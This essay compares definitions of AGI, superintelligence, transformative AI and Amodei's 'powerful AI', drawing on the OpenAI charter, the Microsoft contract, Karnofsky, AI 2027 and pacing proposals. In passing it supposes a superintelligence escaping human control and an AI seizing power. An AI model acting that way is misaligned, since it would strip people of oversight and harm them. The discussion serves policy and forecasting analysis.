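Rebecca Johnson, an expert in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the charter's definition itself. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages and regulation. The threshold for AGI therefore shifts as these change, and AI can cause the changes. If AI translation becomes nearly free, for example, translation will make up a smaller share of the economy's paid work, and an AI's skill at it will count for less towards AGI. Johnson also questioned OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans it referred to and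 what the AI would be smarter at.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For years, the term AGI had financial consequences for Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors, because under the companies' agreement it would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* cites reports that the two companies had agreed to define AGI for this purpose as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

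This threshold does not specify how many fields an AI must master, whom it must outperform or by how much. An AI that was good only at trading shares could meet it, while one that outperformed every expert in every field could fail if competitors with similar models drove prices down to cost. The threshold is easier to measure than the charter's definition because accountants can count profits, but the words "can generate" leave room for argument about profits that nobody has earned yet.

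The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. In October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify a declaration by OpenAI. A later revision removed the trigger, which Siegler described as Microsoft clawing the clause away. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, claiming that AGI had arrived no longer affected Microsoft's access, so he could do it without starting a dispute with an investor. He brought up the contract himself when the reporter asked about a formal declaration.

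### "Superintelligence" as a label

Other companies added adjectives to "superintelligence". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter about "personal superintelligence", an AI for each person that helps them pursue their own goals, make things and be a better friend. He contrasted this with using superintelligence centrally to automate work. The letter describes who would have superintelligence and what they would do with it, but not how capable an AI must be to qualify. Zuckerberg had also left AGI loosely defined. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes him as saying he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

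Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" in an essay that November. He used it for very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to focus on particular domains, such as medicine. This departs further from Bostrom's definition, because it could include a medical system that far surpassed every doctor, which Bostrom would class as narrow AI.

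Bostrom's definition also leaves out the AI's goals and whom it serves. A superintelligence that harmed people would still meet the definition, and much of the worry about superintelligence is about that possibility. Adding "humanist" makes safety and service part of the name. That is reasonable for a company describing what it hopes to build, but people still need the word without the adjective to discuss a superintelligence that escapes human control.

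The United States government went furthest. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would from then on call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes AI "sound fake and it is not fake". Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, noted that the term already refers to intelligence beyond human capabilities. It was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that idea, and the White House did not immediately respond when asked. Walker mentioned no signed order.

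Applied literally, the change would make a spam filter a "super intelligence", and a federal report that discussed both spam filters and AI far beyond the human level would need another word for the latter. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had reserved "superintelligence" for the systems that would need international inspection. Trump applied it to all AI and promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". Walker notes that Trump had been pushing for a new name amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs, and had polled his followers on alternatives. His stated reason was accuracy, though a public-relations motive is plausible.

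### Commercial interest and real progress

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, critics of the AI industry, call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will supposedly bring endless abundance. They argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the organizations trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. The promise of AGI, they say, helps technology companies collect billions while avoiding accountability.

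The Microsoft contract is the best evidence for their account. It defined AGI by profit instead of intelligence, and both companies stood to gain or lose by whether the definition was met. The charter fits their account less well, because OpenAI published it before Microsoft first invested in 2019 and included a promise to give up competing. Their further claim, that AGI does not refer to any particular imminent technology, is hard to assess because some definitions are so modest that Morris and colleagues had already rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in 2023.

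The contract does not establish the motives behind particular statements. Altman dismissed the term AGI in August 2025, when he would probably have said that AGI was close if he had wanted to use the clause against Microsoft. By the time he said that OpenAI had built AGIs, an expert panel had to verify such a claim before it could take effect under the contract. He could have had negotiations in mind on both occasions, but nothing he said shows it. Siegler's view that Brockman used AGI as a marketing term at the Astra launch is also an inference, although Altman's own description of the word makes it an easy one to draw. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* suggested that he was trying to sell chips. Nvidia profits from enthusiasm about AI, but Huang may also believe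 what he wrote.

Toner's argument about jagged capabilities independently supports the reason Altman gave in 2025, that progress had made AGI harder to define. One example of this difficulty is the ARC-AGI challenge, a set of visual reasoning puzzles that Altman called "a North Star toward AGI" in January 2025. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* (2025) quotes him as saying that the test's organizers would treat 85% as a pass and that an OpenAI system had scored 87.5%. Few people thought this settled whether AGI existed, and the organizers then built harder versions. On the third version, with the standard setup, OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8% and Astra scored 66%. With a richer set of tools, Astra scored 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress and added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

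Progress in AI can therefore explain why "AGI" stopped being very informative, and it would have had that effect even if no company had anything to sell. It does not explain why "superintelligence" took over with such a loose meaning. Altman at least tried to say what would count as superintelligence, with his test involving the president and the chief executive. Zuckerberg offered no test, and a company that advertises superintelligence without one can announce that it has achieved it whenever a product is ready.

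## Terms proposed instead: transformative AI and powerful AI

People who find "AGI" too vague have proposed other terms. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects on society. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defined "powerful AI" by listing the abilities it must have. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI.

### Transformative AI

In 2016 the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run it, wanted a term for the kind of AI that mattered most. He judged causes by how many people they affect and how deeply, so he could set aside questions such as whether an AI would have human-like emotions. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about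 "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

This leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways:

- **Science:** it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- **Jobs:** it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages.
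- **AI-centric technology:** it is something like surveillance or autonomous weapons, and itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The jobs condition resembles the definition of AGI that OpenAI put in its charter two years later, but Karnofsky specified how much work counts as "most" and fixed the set of tasks as of a particular date. His version therefore avoids Rebecca Johnson's objection to the charter, that AI could move the threshold by making some of the work nearly free.

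Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be less restrictive than "superintelligence", "AGI" or Müller and Bostrom's HLMI. He thought anything that met one of those definitions would likely meet the jobs condition too. It wouldn't be certain to, because the jobs condition includes a price and the other definitions don't. An AI that could do most professions for $10,000 an hour would be HLMI but fail the jobs condition.

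On the other hand, an AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. It might only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments, but do this well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky wanted to include such an AI because its risks and benefits could be very large, even if they differed from those of a superintelligence. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, partly because he saw many possible routes to it, including this one.

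People also call much smaller changes "transformative". Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress that it meant changes of "extremely large magnitude", as opposed to what others call a "4th industrial revolution". Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone instead proposed three grades. *Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one sector, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. *Transformative AI* could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. *Radically transformative AI* could cause a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. These grades gave "transformative AI" a second meaning with a lower threshold than Karnofsky's, which corresponds to their "radically transformative AI".

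Economic growth is one way to measure whether AI is transformative. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, took a transition like the Industrial Revolution to mean roughly a tenfold acceleration, with the world economy growing by 20–30% a year. At 3% a year an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in less than three. Such growth would be easy to notice, but it might come too late to be a useful signal, or not come at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that people could lose their chance to influence how AI turns out before it has much effect on GDP. An AI that seized power and wrecked the economy would be transformative by Karnofsky's definition, even though growth would be negative.

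### Narrow systems and an unused superintelligence

Suppose no AI ever becomes general, but companies build thousands of separate systems, each good at one thing, such as driving trucks or designing drugs, and together these change the economy as much as steam and factories did. None of them would be AGI or a superintelligence, since every definition of those terms requires breadth, but together they would be transformative AI. The term is most useful in this case, because neither older term would describe what had happened. It would still be hard to say when transformative AI had arrived, because no single system caused the change.

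Suppose a company builds an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, but keeps it on an isolated computer and never uses it. It is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which does not require anyone to use it. It is not transformative by Karnofsky's short definition, because it has not brought about any transition. But it is transformative by his detailed definition if it would be cheap enough to run, because the jobs condition is about what an AI is "capable of". Karnofsky acknowledges that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's grades would also include the unused AI, since they require only the potential to cause change.

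A company probably wouldn't leave a superintelligence unused forever, but it might well do so for some months during safety tests. A regulator would probably care most about the AI in those months, when it can still prevent a release. But a law that applied to transformative AI under Karnofsky's short definition would not cover the AI yet.

A technology's effects can take decades to appear. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam contributed little to British growth before about 1830. An observer in 1800 would have needed to predict railways to decide whether the steam engine was transformative. AI may spread faster, but calling an AI transformative before its effects arrive is still a forecast. Someone who expects regulation and slow adoption to limit an AI's effects may not call it transformative, however capable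 it is.

### Amodei's list

When Karnofsky wrote his definition, Amodei was one of the three technical advisers he had talked to most about the subject. In October 2024, by then the head of Anthropic, Amodei took the other approach. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wanted to describe what could happen in the 5 to 10 years after very capable AI exists, so he needed a starting point that did not depend on the effects. He rejected "AGI" as "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He preferred "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", and gave the former a list of properties:

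| Property | What powerful AI requires | How the expert survey treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing | HLMI: as good as a typical human; superintelligence: greatly surpasses every human |
| Tools and interfaces | everything a person working remotely can use, with more skill than the most capable humans | not mentioned |
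| Autonomy | carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | not mentioned, though most professions involve such tasks |
| Body | none, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment | not mentioned, though manual professions count |
| Speed | roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | not mentioned |
| Copies | millions, which can work separately or together | not mentioned |

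Amodei summed up the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A model in 2024 could already work at the speed he listed, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps 20.

Powerful AI performs at a far higher level than HLMI, since a typical human, or even a typical biologist, is not close to winning a Nobel Prize. It might fall short of HLMI only because it lacks a body. HLMI has to carry out most professions, and an AI that works through a computer cannot do a plumber's job without a robot capable of the work. If "most professions" includes a lot of manual work, an AI could be powerful without being HLMI.

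Powerful AI overlaps with the survey's superintelligence. For remote work, Amodei's AI has to exceed "the most capable humans in the world", which means exceeding "every human", but the survey's superintelligence has to exceed them greatly. His other comparison, being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, is looser because an AI could be smarter than one winner without being smarter than all of them. There is also no Nobel Prize in programming, mathematics or engineering, three of the fields he lists.

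Speed makes the overlap larger. Müller and Bostrom did not say whether speed counts, so it is unclear whether an AI that drafts slightly better contracts than the best lawyer, and does in one minute what takes that lawyer an hour, would "greatly surpass" the lawyer. The number of copies could also bring powerful AI near the threshold for superintelligence set by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who compare an ASI with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of work every year, about fifty times as much as 20,000 experts do in ten years. But more labour does not guarantee better results, and Amodei expected slow experiments, missing data and human institutions to limit what such an AI could do.

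Readers have interpreted Amodei's list differently. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* suggests that others might call what it describes AGI or "even" artificial superintelligence. Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) describes a later Amodei essay, which repeats the list, as a warning about AI "as capable as humans across many domains". The list requires much more than that, so "powerful AI" is more precise than "AGI" only for people who read the definition.

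### Amodei's words since then

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the definition almost word for word and called powerful AI the level that raised "civilizational concerns" for him. He then asked readers to imagine a literal country of 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". This is a higher standard than the definition, because "a Nobel Prize winner" has become "any" and "smarter" has become "much more capable". The comparison group and the margin are now practically the same as in the survey's definition of superintelligence. The speed also differs, from 10–100 times human speed in the definition to "hundreds of times" in the thought experiment.

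Amodei probably did not intend to redefine "powerful AI", since he was using the "country of geniuses" as an analogy to make the danger vivid. But a reader who remembers only the analogy, and not his list of the properties of powerful AI, will picture a superintelligence.

In June 2026, Amodei was still writing about "powerful AI" and the "country of geniuses" in a policy essay. That autumn, his main subject became the speed of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, calls for AI companies to slow down. It uses the terms "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds the next generation of AI, and "critical levels of capability". The introduction to the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), uses "powerful AI" once and does not use "AGI". "Super Intelligence" appears there in the name of a White House accord. Amodei's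 usual terms are now "frontier AI", for the most capable models at any given time, and "full recursive self-improvement".

Amodei's critics use the word "superintelligence", which he leaves out. Mowshowitz (2026), for example, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is "racing to superintelligence".

The change in vocabulary follows a change in Amodei's view of AI progress. In a 2024 footnote, he expected AI that builds better AI to matter less than one might imagine, because other factors would limit progress. By September 2026 he thought it was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer. A term that identifies the next model is more useful to someone with that worry than a term for an end point.

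The thresholds in Amodei's proposals compare AI with other AI. Anthropic promised that if a new model "advances the frontier of capabilities", it would wait 14 days after training the model before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. The law Amodei wants would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on models that are "significantly more capable", according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

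Neither threshold mentions humans, so nobody has to decide which humans to compare against. But "significantly" is as vague as "most" was in the survey. A company could also release ten models, each 5% better than the last on some measure, and end up 63% ahead without any step looking significant. To prevent this, a law would have to apply the threshold to the combined improvement.

### Steps from automated coding to superintelligence

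Another alternative divides the path from human level to superintelligence into steps. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with four milestones. A *superhuman coder* does the coding of an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the whole job of the best AI researcher, also much faster and more cheaply. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher. Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The scenario places all four milestones between March 2027 and about the end of that year.

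The first three milestones are deliberately narrow. An AI could pass the third while still being bad at teaching children or selling houses. The scenario predicts that AI research will be the bottleneck, so an AI that excels at it would soon lead to AI that excels at other work. If that is right, the date of "AGI" hardly matters for forecasting superintelligence.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model with later dates and revised milestones. It replaced the superhuman coder with an *automated coder*, which could take over from an AI company's entire coding staff. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies, but a company that still needs some of its programmers does not have an automated coder. The project also added a milestone for AI at least as good as top human experts at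 virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI would fall into the gap that Genewein and colleagues left unnamed.

The revised definition of "superintelligence" specifies how far an AI must surpass the best humans. Its lead over them must be twice their lead over the median professional. In chess, if the median grandmaster is rated 2500 and the best player 2850, the gap is 350 points, so a superintelligent player would need a rating of 3550. The strongest chess programs are around that level on their own rating lists, although those ratings are not directly comparable with human ones.

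Few other activities have such a scale. It is hard to say how much better the best novelist is than the median one, let alone what twice that difference would look like. Still, the definition specifies how large the AI's lead must be, which "greatly exceeds" does not, and the required lead varies by field. Where the best people are only slightly ahead of their colleagues, the AI does not need to be far ahead of the best.

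### What a forecaster or lawmaker could check

A forecaster needs a question that someone will be able to settle afterwards. A lawmaker needs a threshold that someone can apply beforehand. The terms do unequally well at the two jobs:

| Term | What one could check | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | growth, wages and employment, mostly after the fact | how big the transition must be, and how much of it AI caused |
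| Powerful AI | each ability on the list, by testing a model before its release | which Nobel Prize winner, which fields are "relevant", and what to call an AI with most of the properties |
| *AI 2027* milestones | whether an AI company can do without its human coders and researchers | how to measure the margin in fields without a rating scale |
| Models that advance the frontier | scores of new and old models on the same tests | which tests to use, and how large an advance counts |

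Transformative AI suits forecasters who can wait for the outcome, because a question about whether annual economic growth will reach 30% by a given year will have a clear answer, even if people disagree about the cause. Powerful AI is better for lawmakers, because inspectors can test a model that nobody outside the company has used. They can also record partial success. For instance, AI has already proved unsolved theorems, which is one of Amodei's examples, and inspectors can note this without deciding whether powerful AI has arrived.

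A term that experts use carefully may also change meaning in a statute. LawAI points out that courts in many jurisdictions interpret words by their "ordinary meaning", so a judge could reasonably decide that "transformative AI" covers a chatbot that has transformed customer service.

Precise numbers avoid that problem but can go out of date. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that, according to LawAI, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective. A rule about models that advance the frontier would not need such updates, but it would not cover a dangerous model from a company a few months behind the leader.
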